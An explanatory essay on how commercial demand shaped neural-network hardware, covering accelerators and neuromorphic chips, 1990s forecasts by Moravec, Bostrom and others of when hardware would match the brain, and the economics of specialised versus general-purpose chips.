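# Commercial demand and the development of neural-network hardware

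## What is neural-network hardware, and why was its market in doubt?

Neural-network hardware is any chip or machine designed mainly to run artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most of today's speech recognition, image recognition and machine-written text. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how the available machines shape research, lists Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron machine, which computed a one-layer network, among the early single-purpose computers. Such machines found few customers for decades afterwards.

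That commercial weakness matters for forecasting artificial intelligence because chips improve fastest when many customers buy them. In the 1980s and 1990s, customers bought chips that ran ordinary programs. If they kept doing so, neural-network hardware would stay scarce and expensive, and machines that work somewhat like brains would arrive late or never. Judging this argument requires knowing what a neural network computes and why an ordinary processor is slow at it.

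### What a network computes

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (a number that sets the strength of the connection), adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. Training a network means adjusting the weights, a little at a time, until the outputs fit a set of examples.

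A layer might have three inputs, with values 2, 1 and 3, and two outputs, A and B. The weights leading to A might be 0.5, −1 and 2, and those leading to B might be 1, 3 and −2.

- A: (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (2 × 3) = 1 − 1 + 6 = 6, which the function leaves at 6.
- B: (1 × 2) + (3 × 1) + (−2 × 3) = 2 + 3 − 6 = −1, which the function turns into 0.

The layer takes six multiplications, four additions and two uses of the function, so a single calculating unit needs twelve steps. But no multiplication uses the result of another, so six units could do them all in one step. Two units could then work out the two sums side by side in two steps and apply the function in one more, for a total of four steps.

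The gap grows quickly with size. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes two million operations, including a million multiplications that do not depend on each other. Given enough units, the multiplications take one step, the additions take ten (adding in pairs halves the list each time) and the function takes one, for a total of twelve steps instead of two million. Only the layers have to run in order, because each needs the output of the one before it. Mathematicians write the whole calculation as a grid of weights times a list of inputs, which is why designers of neural-network chips talk so much about matrix multiplication.

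### Why a sequential processor is slow at it

A sequential processor, such as the central processor (CPU) of a personal computer, carries out stored instructions one after another and fetches its data from a separate memory. Engineers call this the von Neumann design, after the mathematician John von Neumann. In *On the Basis of Brain*, the economists Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020) trace both its strength and its weakness to how it uses memory. Because the processor can access memory at every instruction, it can perform operations such as division, comparison and multiplication in any order, and so it can run nearly any program. But accessing memory takes time and energy. All the data must pass through one channel, and the processor often waits for it, a problem known as the von Neumann bottleneck.

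This bottleneck is severe for neural networks. In the worked layer, the processor fetches each weight for just one multiplication. A layer with a million weights therefore needs a million fetches for every example, unless the chip can keep the weights close by. CPUs could not train large networks, but Hooker goes further and concludes that on CPUs "it simply wasn't possible to train deep neural networks with multiple layers". That is too strong, since she cites a multi-layer network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989.

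Parallel units help by dividing the independent multiplications among themselves. Vector processors, which Cray Research sold for supercomputing from the 1970s, apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. In Prytkova and Vannuccini's example, multiplying two lists of twenty numbers takes one instruction instead of about twenty. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with hundreds or thousands of simple parallel units that manufacturers first sold for computer games, works on the same principle. A GPU still goes back to memory between instructions, so the bottleneck remains, and it is useful only when the work is regular enough to keep most of its units busy. Neural networks meet this condition because their computations are highly regular.

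### Two kinds of chip under one name

"Neural-network hardware" covers two quite different things, and much confusion about the market comes from running them together.

An AI accelerator is a digital chip specialised for the arithmetic above. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which the company announced in 2016, is the standard example. It contains a wired grid of identical units, each of which multiplies and adds. In a grid for the worked layer, six units would hold one weight each; the inputs would pass from unit to unit, and the sums would build up on the way without a trip to memory after every product. Prytkova and Vannuccini credit the design with hundreds of thousands of operations per clock cycle. The weights still have to reach the grid from memory in the first place, and the grid is of little use for anything less regular than a matrix. Nothing about it resembles a nerve cell. (A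 GPU for computer games falls outside the definition, though manufacturers later redesigned GPUs with neural networks in mind, and those do an accelerator's job.)

A neuromorphic chip copies features of the nervous system in its physical structure. Brain cells signal to each other mainly through brief impulses called spikes. In an interview for the chip designer Arm, the engineer Steve Furber likened these to a cell going "ping" every so often. His machine SpiNNaker takes its name from "spiking neural network architecture". A unit in a spiking network adds up the pulses it receives, while the total slowly drains away. When the total passes a threshold, the unit sends a pulse of its own and starts again. If the threshold is 1 and each pulse adds 0.4, three pulses trigger the unit only if they arrive close together. The timing of pulses therefore carries information, unlike in the worked layer.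 Neuromorphic designers also tend to put memory next to the computing units, just as a synapse both stores and applies a connection's strength.

The appeal of neuromorphic chips is their low energy use, since a unit that receives no spikes does almost no work. Prytkova and Vannuccini describe the chips as an analog version of the accelerator's design. That fits some, but two of their own examples, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, use digital circuits. Spikes and the placement of memory are better ways to identify neuromorphic chips.

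The difference matters because AI accelerators eventually found a very large market and neuromorphic chips have not. A forecast that neural-network hardware would fail to sell was thus wrong about accelerators and, so far, roughly right about neuromorphic chips.

### Brain-like software is another matter

A program can resemble a brain even if the hardware it runs on does not. The clearest case is brain emulation, running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which one might attempt this. A model at the third level keeps only the average activity of cells or groups of cells, much as ordinary artificial neural networks do. The fourth level adds individual spikes, the fifth adds the electrical state of the cell membrane, and the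 eleventh is quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, participants favoured a level between the fourth and the sixth.

All of these would be software. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brain activity is computable, or that any part of it which is not makes no difference to behaviour. If so, a spiking network can run on a sequential processor as a list of instructions, given enough memory and time. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998, with postscripts added until 2008) mentions a real attempt, the Blue Brain project, which the Swiss institute EPFL and IBM began in 2005 to model a column of 10,000 nerve cells on a supercomputer. The reverse, running less brain-like networks on specialised hardware, is more common. AI accelerators routinely run networks trained by backpropagation, a method of adjusting weights that Bostrom calls biologically unrealistic.

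The choice of hardware affects how fast and how cheaply a brain-like program runs. Whether the program can run at all depends on computability and the size of the machine.

### Doubts about the buyers

Staying in the chip business was very expensive even in the 1990s. Bostrom estimated that a new chip required about 400 engineers, that a modern factory cost more than $2 billion, and that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development. A company with a neural chip had to recover its share of such costs from customers, and there were several reasons to think it could not.

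One reason for doubt was the steady progress of ordinary processors. Hooker points out that a specialised chip could lose its advantage to the next generation of general-purpose ones, so manufacturers had little reason to risk an unusual design when a familiar one was reliably profitable. Another reason was software. Programs for sequential machines ran on a whole family of computers, whereas, as Prytkova and Vannuccini explain, parallel designs had no common programming model, and programmers wrote software for one particular machine. A customer who bought a neural computer gave up existing programs and had no assurance that the new ones would remain usable if the vendor went out of business. Economists say a market is locked in when it keeps an existing technology for such reasons.

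Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who pioneered neuromorphic chips, told *Wired* in 1994 that neural networks would not take over the world in five years, in an interview kept in Elon University's archive of predictions. "Whenever you're fighting uphill against an entrenched technology," he said, you have to pick a task where you have a small edge. Jim Bochnowski of Technology Venture Investors, an investor in Synaptics, the company built on work by Mead and Federico Faggin, had earlier been even less sure. "We might be too early," he said in The Scientist's *Neural Net Scientists Take Long View*.

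Another explanation for the missing customers is that the products did not yet do enough. In the same article, the Caltech researcher Yaser Abu-Mostafa complained of hype and said the unsolved problem was "generalizable learning", getting a machine to apply its experience to new cases. A slide headed *The verdict (1999)*, from a talk on neuromorphic engineering, lists vision and hearing chips as achievements of the field but also states that it had produced "no smart systems". If buyers stayed away because the networks were poor, better networks might have brought them back regardless of the software they already owned. The two explanations are hard to separate because researchers without fast hardware had trouble finding out how good a large network could be.

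### The argument in full

Put in order, the case for a delay looks like this:

1. Brain-like machine intelligence needs neural-network hardware, or would come much sooner with it.
2. Such hardware improves only through large, sustained investment, which sales must pay for.
3. Buyers want chips that run existing sequential software, so the sales will not come.

*Conclusion:* investment stays with sequential processors, and brain-like machine intelligence comes late or not at all.

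This argument is reconstructed from pieces that writers supplied at different times, and no known early text combines them all. Sandberg asks a one-line question about special hardware for modelling neurons in the debate that Hanson (1998) opened in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Hooker's essay comes closest to the whole argument, but she was explaining a delay of decades that had already happened.

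The first premise contains two claims of very different strength. If brain-like programs can run on any sufficiently large computer, "needs" is false, and the conclusion that the chip market prevents machine intelligence outright loses its support. "Much sooner" is more plausible, and *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992) gives figures for how much faster neural hardware might be. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The Ricoh RN100, a neural computer of the day, performed 128 million, and he estimated that such machines were about a thousand times faster than a network run in software on an ordinary PC. He wrote that ordinary computers double in speed every eighteen months. A neural computer would become four times faster in the same period, because it would have twice as many units, each running twice as fast. On that assumption,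 it would match the brain in about twenty years, by 2012.

Kurzweil did not consider what would happen if nobody bought neural computers, but we can estimate it from his numbers. A PC that starts a thousand times behind and doubles in performance every eighteen months would need about 56 years to reach the same goal, arriving near 2048, 36 years later than the neural computer. About 15 of those 36 years come from the neural computer's head start, and the other 21 from its faster rate of improvement. Kurzweil had thin evidence for that rate (Ricoh's newest model was twelve times faster than the one of two years before), and sustaining it would require paying customers throughout.

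The second premise is right that developing the hardware takes money, but it is vague about which product's sales must supply it. Sales of another product can fund improvements in parallel chips. In Hooker's account, this rescued neural networks, because people who played computer games had paid for the GPU. She calls this a fluke, and a 1990 survey of demand for neural computers would certainly not have revealed it.

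The third premise is that customers must choose between one kind of chip and the other. Prytkova and Vannuccini think the two are complements. A CPU can run the old software and hand the matrix arithmetic to an accelerator beside it, so the customer gives up nothing. This answers the premise well for accelerators but less well for neuromorphic chips, whose buyers can also keep their CPUs but must find spiking programs worth running.

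Bostrom expected the computer industry to keep investing as long as there was competition and profit to be had. Such general demand does not show which kind of chip will get the money, but his forecast did not depend on that. He argued that brain-like computation is so parallel that one could produce a great number of moderately fast processors and connect them, and such processors were already on sale.

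## What did forecasters in the 1990s say about special hardware for AI?

Bostrom took part of his calculation from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who also expected ordinary chips to be enough. Moravec based his forecast on computers that people would buy for other reasons. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve at the same pace as the machines available to researchers. He worked out how fast a machine would have to be to match a person, and when such a machine would be cheap. Several readers asked why he had left out special hardware or special funding, and he replied in print.

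### From the retina to the brain

Moravec measured speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and needed a rate for converting nerve tissue to MIPS. He based it on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understand its function well and robot-vision programs do a similar job.

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, one for each patch of the image, that indicate edges and movement. It updates them about ten times a second.
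2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each of these detections. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS (10⁸ MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second).

The last step is the weakest. In the commentary that Hanson opened, Anders Sandberg preferred to compare neuron counts, and he estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, but by his numbers it was ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg also counted the spikes that travel between groups of neurons in the cortex, which gave 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times more than Moravec's figure. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that evolution can build one large neuron as easily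 as two small ones. Even a hundredfold error would move the predicted date by less than seven years if computers double in speed every year.

Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 256 special chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program uses about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he counted their close match as evidence for his estimate. This evidence is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

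Deep Blue is better evidence about special hardware. Moravec estimated its general-purpose power at 1,000 MIPS, so the chess chips made it about 3,000 times more powerful at chess.

### Why the machine had to cost $1,000

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to be powerful enough for a human-like machine within a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use them for AI. Their owners needed them for scientific calculations that no cheaper machine could do, and millions of people could already do the work of an artificial human. He wrote that human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain".

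To estimate when that moment would come, Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months by the late 1990s. An AI researcher's machine in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take between seventeen and eighteen more doublings, which would happen by around 2016 with a doubling every year, or around 2024 with one every eighteen months. Moravec himself expected suitable machines in the 2020s, and 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030.

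This forecast does not require anyone to buy a computer for AI. Moravec's earlier forecasts did, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he saw that no such project was coming, and he hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty years if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely to him, so he instead estimated when an ordinary $10,000 computer would be powerful enough, and arrived at 2020 or 2030.

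His predicted date had slipped by about forty years. Over the same period he had raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold, but that explains only five of those years at the price trend he used in 1974, a hundredfold fall every decade. Most of the remaining delay is the time it takes for a project costing billions to become an ordinary purchase.

The $1,000 threshold is doubtful. Katja Grace (2015) calculated in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* that a $1,000 machine working forty hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn at least several hundred times that. She expected someone to build a human-like machine by the time it cost about $1 million, which would be a little over a decade before Moravec's date.

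### Would special hardware get there sooner?

In the commentary, Moravec never directly answered Sandberg's one-line question about special hardware. He told Sandberg that the brain has to rely on masses of very slow components, whereas robots have fast serial processors, and that methods tailored to particular situations seemed much better for robots than neural networks. Moravec turned out to be wrong about neural networks, but anyone who shared his view had little reason to want hardware for them.

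Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect at Netrix Corporation, made a fuller objection. He agreed that special hardware had usually been more trouble than it was worth, but noted that Moravec assumed the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer. Moravec's own paper included a counterexample, Deep Blue. Clemmensen proposed generalising its design with reprogrammable logic chips, such as those made by Xilinx and Altera, which customers can reconfigure by loading a new circuit design. He guessed that one $20 Altera chip could do the job of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips. A full set would cost a little over $5,000, and the owner could plug it into a high-end desktop computer and load different circuits when the task changed.

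The economic case for this proposal is its strongest part, and the engineering is much less certain. Other industries already bought these chips in quantity, so Clemmensen expected them to improve about as fast as ordinary computers even if nobody bought them for AI. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI might already be available, but Deep Blue's chips reached only 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's target, and only on chess. Somebody would still have had to find equally efficient circuits for vision, language and everything else.

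Moravec conceded that special hardware sometimes helped and named two examples: the signal-processing chips in modems, and the graphics hardware that manufacturers were starting to put beside ordinary processors. "But even there the advantage may be fleeting," he wrote. Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary processors had become fast enough to do the job in software. In robotics, he had watched people build special computers for vision that took about five years to become usable, by which time general-purpose machines offered the same power for less. (His own trial of the Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer, had gone much the same way.)

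This reply is stronger when the special hardware's advantage is small. Moravec wrote that a general-purpose machine may use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. If ordinary computers double in speed every eighteen months, they become ten times faster in five years. The vision computers took about that long to become usable, so a tenfold advantage would be gone by then. Deep Blue's 3,000-fold advantage would last about seventeen years, even if nobody improved the chess chips. If the special chip improves as fast as the ordinary one, as Clemmensen expected of his, the advantage does not shrink. Clemmensen also pointed out that the tasks needing special hardware keep changing. Processors had taken over the work of telephone modems, but the faster ADSL modems needed special hardware again.

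### Who would pay for it?

Another reader, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million trying to build human-level AI, when governments spent vastly more to test competing theories of particle physics. He thought it would be worth the money just to prove it was possible, and that $30 or $40 million might even produce a machine smarter than people, which could then design better and cheaper ones. Moravec replied that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people saw a need for AI or expected it to pay off. He compared it to atomic physics before the Second World War, which hardly anyone in power cared about until the atomic bomb was developed.

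Moravec also doubted that more expensive computers would save much time. In a simple model he wrote for Hanson, a thousand researchers each have a computer that costs $100,000 a year, starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year at the same price. The computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funders keep only ten researchers and give each a $10 million computer, those computers reach the same power in year 14. Spending a hundred times as much on each computer saves only six years, and Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries. Hanson replied that Moravec still had to specify how many experiments the work would take and what each would cost.

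Moravec's model also assumed that money buys more computing of the same kind, so that twice the money gives twice the power, a gap Hanson did not mention. The assumption is true of buying computers but not of designing them. Deep Blue's designers, building on an earlier machine by students at Carnegie Mellon, gained a factor of 3,000 from a new kind of chip. Moravec said chess got this treatment because the best chess computers earned their sponsors millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Nobody in the exchange discussed spending Villa's $20 million on a chip for neural networks. Bostrom put the number of engineers for a new chip at 400. At Moravec's figure of $100,000 a year per researcher, one year's work on a mainstream design would have cost about $40 million.

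Moravec hoped robots would bring in the money instead. The user of an office computer can handle the hard parts of a problem, such as getting data from the physical world, but a robot has to see and move on its own. Each improvement in AI would therefore help sell robots. He hoped a mass market for household and utility robots would take off within ten years, and he expected investment would then far exceed any government programme.

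### Bostrom's dates and his argument from demand

Bostrom used Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as his lower estimate for the brain. He got his upper estimate, roughly 10¹⁷, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The upper estimate is for simulating every neuron separately. The lower one assumes programmers can replace each group of a thousand neurons with something much simpler.

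The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom estimated that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, after about six doublings, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, after about sixteen. The earlier dates assume that speed doubles every twelve months, and the later dates every eighteen. He allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines. His earliest date is about twenty years before Moravec's, although both used the same figure for the brain, because Bostrom estimated when the first such machine would exist and Moravec estimated when a household could afford one.

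In a postscript of October 1998, Bostrom reported that Irvine Sensors Corporation had found a way to stack chips, which allowed many more connections between neighbouring chips. Too few connections had been a bottleneck for neural networks built in hardware. Bostrom thought engineers could now, in principle, make an arbitrarily large cube of neural-network modules, but he did not name anyone who would buy one.

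Bostrom's argument about demand also doesn't identify a buyer for neural-network hardware. He argued that every step towards superintelligence brings enormous economic payoffs, such as better drugs, less boring or dangerous work, and entertainment. He added that the military would want it too, and that opponents would find no natural place to stop. This is a persuasive argument that people would choose to develop superintelligence, which was the question he was asking. But general demand for better computers may even draw investment away from neural-network hardware. Hugo de Garis, whom Clemmensen mentioned for simulating neurons on Xilinx chips, wrote in *The Artilect War* that a company will probably go out of business if a rival brings out a microprocessor that is 30% faster, six months early. A manager under that pressure puts the engineers on the next microprocessor and has few to spare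 for a neural chip.

Moravec's history of AI raises a different difficulty for Bostrom's argument from demand. By Moravec's account, computer power in general grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. Funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, so each group bought a cheaper machine. These machines cost millions of dollars in the 1960s and about $10,000 in the mid-1980s. For thirty years, general demand for better computers made AI research cheaper without giving its programs more computing power. Bostrom quoted this history to explain why AI had stagnated, but he did not apply it to his argument from demand. The pattern ended around 1990, when 1 MIPS cost $1,000 and researchers had no need to buy anything cheaper. After that, AI gained from every improvement that ordinary customers paid for. Bostrom's argument works from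 that point on, but only for programs that run well on the chips those customers buy.

### How the forecasts fared

The hardware arrived roughly on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005, within Bostrom's window for the lower estimate. In 2015, Grace calculated that computing power equal to Moravec's estimate for the brain cost about $3 an hour, so researchers could afford it within the extra decade that Bostrom had allowed. She also found that prices were close to Moravec's old curve, although he had by then lengthened his forecast because he thought cost reductions had slowed. If prices kept falling tenfold every four years, the rate Grace estimated, $1,000 would have bought that much computing power by about 2023.

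Human-like machines did not arrive with the first computers of that power. Grace noted that the robot revolution would have begun by 2015 if Moravec's estimate were right and hardware mattered much more than software. At least one of those assumptions must therefore be false. Wlodzislaw Duch, another of the 1998 commentators, had warned that speed was only one necessary condition. By 2008 Bostrom gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

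Moravec expected special hardware for modems and graphics to lose its advantage. He was right about modems, but graphics hardware developed into the GPU, which researchers later used to train neural networks. Clemmensen favored a different chip but was right about the arrangement, in which many programmable units sit beside an ordinary processor and other customers buy them in bulk for their own reasons.

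Robots developed more slowly than Moravec expected. He had predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with abilities like a lizard's, would vacuum, dust and take out the garbage, in a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. In 2004 his company, Seegrid, was building self-navigating vehicles with what he called the brainpower of a guppy. The money for AI's hardware came not from robot buyers but first from people who played computer games, and later from companies such as Google, which wanted neural networks for their online services.

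## How does demand make one kind of chip improve faster than another?

Chip makers pay for new designs and factories with the money they earn from selling chips, or with money that investors provide because they expect sales. A kind of chip with many customers can therefore afford bigger improvements than one with few customers, and each improvement attracts more of them. For ordinary processors, the cycle went like this:

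1. A few buyers with urgent needs, such as the military and the space programme, paid high prices for early computers.
2. Manufacturers spent the revenue on better designs and on factories that could make smaller components.
3. The new chips did more work per dollar, so industries that had found computers too expensive began to buy them.
4. Sales to those industries paid for the next round.

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave economists the standard account of such cycles. It defines a general purpose technology as one that many industries use, that has a lot of room for technical improvement, and that makes its users' own research more productive. The third feature keeps the cycle going. A faster processor makes it worthwhile to write a program that would have run too slowly before, and the program then gives people a reason to buy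 the processor.

The cycle can also run too slowly. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that if chip makers and their customers deal with each other only as buyers and sellers, both will innovate "too little, too late", because neither side collects the full benefit of its own work or can easily foresee what the other will invent. Industries also join the cycle at different times. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models the spread of the transistor as one industry adopting it after another, with some far behind the rest.

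Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, apply this theory to the choice between general-purpose and specialised chips. Their history of the microprocessor begins in 1969, when the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel designed a general-purpose processor, the 4004 of 1971, and programmed it to work as a calculator. Unlike a dedicated calculator chip, the 4004 was something Intel could also sell to people who had no use for calculators. Thompson and Spanuth quote an estimate that processors became about 400,000 times faster over the following 45 years.

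A product with many uses does not always start such a cycle. In the 1910s, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold an $11.50 electric motor that customers could attach to a sewing machine and other household appliances. A sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income, so sharing one motor made sense. But motors did not improve fast enough for one model to be powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a fan, so manufacturers eventually designed a different motor for each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth conclude that processors stayed general because their performance per dollar rose quickly.

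### How sales volume sets the price

A chip has two kinds of cost. The fixed cost covers designing it and preparing the factory to make it, and the maker pays this once. The variable cost is what it takes to manufacture each additional chip. The cost per chip is therefore:

cost per chip = variable cost + fixed cost / number of chips sold

Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a specialised chip at about $30 million with an older manufacturing process, or $80 million with the newest one. They estimate the variable cost at $50 per chip, based on Intel's 2015 manufacturing costs of about $20 billion for some 400 million processors. Intel's accounts suggest that the fixed cost of an ordinary processor adds roughly another $50 per chip, for a total of $100.

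| Specialised chips sold | Share of the $30 million | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $30,050 |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $3,050 |
| 83,000 | $361 | $411 |
| 600,000 | $50 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | $30 | $80 |

A specialised chip costs 300 times as much as an ordinary one if only a thousand people want it, and less than an ordinary one if a million do. Climate models could in theory run more precisely on specialised hardware, but there are too few climate researchers to pay for it. Large demand is not enough if the work is unsuitable for specialised hardware. Banks and shops would buy plenty of chips for processing transactions, but transactions arrive unpredictably, and it is dangerous to handle two withdrawals from the same account in parallel.

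### How long an advantage lasts

A simple formula shows how soon a specialised chip loses its advantage, as Moravec warned it might. Suppose the chip is k times as fast as an ordinary processor today and never changes, while ordinary processors improve by a fraction g each year. After t years, an ordinary processor is (1 + g)^t times as fast as it was at the start. It catches up when (1 + g)^t = k, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

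t = ln k / ln(1 + g)

For a tenfold advantage, ln k is 2.30. If ordinary processors improve by 48% a year, the advantage lasts 2.30 / 0.392, or about 6 years. If they improve by 10% a year, it lasts 2.30 / 0.095, or about 24 years, which gives the chip's maker four times as long to find customers.

A specialised chip with enough customers also improves. If it gets better by a fraction h each year and ordinary processors by a fraction g, they take ln k / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)] years to overcome its k-fold advantage. With ordinary processors improving at 48% a year and the specialised chip at 30%, a tenfold advantage lasts about 18 years. Sales help to determine both rates. A neural-network chip that nobody bought in the 1990s did not improve, while PC sales paid for improvements to the processors it competed with.

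### When is a specialised chip worth buying?

Catching up is not quite the right test for a buyer, who cares about the total work a chip does for its price. Thompson and Spanuth therefore compare one specialised chip with the series of ordinary processors that the same money would buy, each replaced after four years. They call the length of this series T:

T = 4 years × (cost of the specialised chip / cost of an ordinary processor)

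Over T years, a specialised chip that is k times as fast does k × T units of work, where an ordinary processor of today does one unit a year. The ordinary processors do more each year as they improve. Adding up their work and dividing by T gives the speed-up at which the two choices are equally good:

k = [(1 + g)^T − 1] / [T × ln(1 + g)]

At 83,000 chips, for example, the specialised chip costs $411, or 4.11 times as much as an ordinary one, and T is 16.5 years. The formula then gives a break-even speed-up of about 100 if ordinary processors improve at 48% a year, and about 2 if they improve at 8% a year.

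Both rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quality-adjusted price index for processors. By that measure, performance per dollar rose by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many chips a maker must sell in the fastest and slowest of these periods. The table shows their results, along with the value of T that their formula implies.

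| Speed-up | Chips needed, 2000–2004 | T | Chips needed, 2008–2013 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 16 years | 15,000 | 82 years |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 46 years |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 17 years |

Thompson and Spanuth consider a tenfold speed-up realistic, based on the programs that ran faster on Google's TPU. In the early 2000s, a chip with that speed-up would have needed 167,000 sales. Ordinary processors would have caught up after 6 years, but by then the specialised chip would have done enough extra work to make up for being slower in the last 3 of the 9 years.

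The values of T are the weak point, because few companies keep a chip for 16 years, let alone 82. A buyer who scraps every chip after four years could spend the $411 price of one specialised chip on about four ordinary processors at once. If the work can be split between them, the specialised chip has to be about four times as fast as one of them in both periods. The fall from a 100-fold to a 2-fold requirement therefore depends heavily on the assumption that buyers keep specialised chips for a very long time.

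The formula also favours ordinary processors by assuming that they improve continuously after purchase. Thompson and Spanuth defend this assumption by arguing that large users are always replacing some of their machines. But it explains an odd result in the table, where a chip that sells a million copies, and so costs $20 less than an ordinary one, still has to be twice as fast. If owners instead replace their processors every four years, the 100-fold requirement for 83,000 chips in 2000–2004 drops to about 49-fold.

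The 8% figure is also uncertain. Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge that economists dispute the price index, and they cite a standard speed test on which processors were still improving by 22% a year after 2005. The test does not measure price, but if processor prices stayed the same, a market of 83,000 chips would require roughly an eightfold speed-up. Slower progress in ordinary processors still makes a long-lived specialised chip a better purchase, though probably by much less than the drop from 100 to 2 suggests.

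The cost of rewriting software further raises the number of specialised chips that must be sold. Thompson and Spanuth estimate this cost at $11 a line, so 100,000 lines add about $1 million to the fixed cost. Microsoft Office, with roughly 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million to rewrite. The number of chips needed rises in proportion to the fixed cost, so a chip that ran Office ten times faster in 2000–2004 would have required sales of almost 3 million units. Neural networks need less rewriting because a short program can run a very large network.

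### Why ordinary processors slowed down

A processor's clock sets the pace at which it carries out instructions. For decades, manufacturers could run the clock faster every time they made transistors smaller. (Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip.) Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out the reason in 1974, and Prytkova and Vannuccini give the arithmetic for a typical step, in which every dimension shrinks by 30%:

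- Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
- Signals take only 0.7 times as long, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- The transistors also work at a lower voltage, and therefore use less energy.

The lower voltage kept the chip from overheating. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its size and to the square of the voltage, so it falls to about 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.34 of what it was. Each transistor switches 1.4 times as often, so it gives off about half as much heat as before. Since there are twice as many transistors, the chip as a whole gets no hotter.

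This stopped working around 2005. Transistors leak some current even when off, and the leakage grows if designers lower the voltages too far. If voltages could not fall further, the same shrinking step would roughly double the heat from each square millimetre. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip but could no longer keep raising the clock speed, and some chips had to leave part of their circuitry idle to avoid overheating. Annual improvement on the speed test that Thompson and Spanuth cite fell from 52% in 1985–2005 to 22% afterwards.

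Parallel chips lost less, because they can turn extra transistors into extra calculating units. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server processor with an Nvidia GPU. The GPU's clock runs at about a third of the speed, but it does 3,584 calculations at a time, compared with 28 for the Intel chip. Neural networks can use nearly all of that parallelism.

The slowdown also shows that demand alone does not guarantee improvement. Sales of PCs grew by 9% a year from 2000 to 2010, just as improvement in performance per dollar was collapsing. Customers' money was still funding development, and Intel spent $183 billion on research, development and new factories between 2008 and 2017. Few customers had moved to specialised chips by 2010, since only a handful of the 500 fastest supercomputers used such chips before then. Physical limits therefore started the slowdown, and the loss of customers could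 only have made it worse later.

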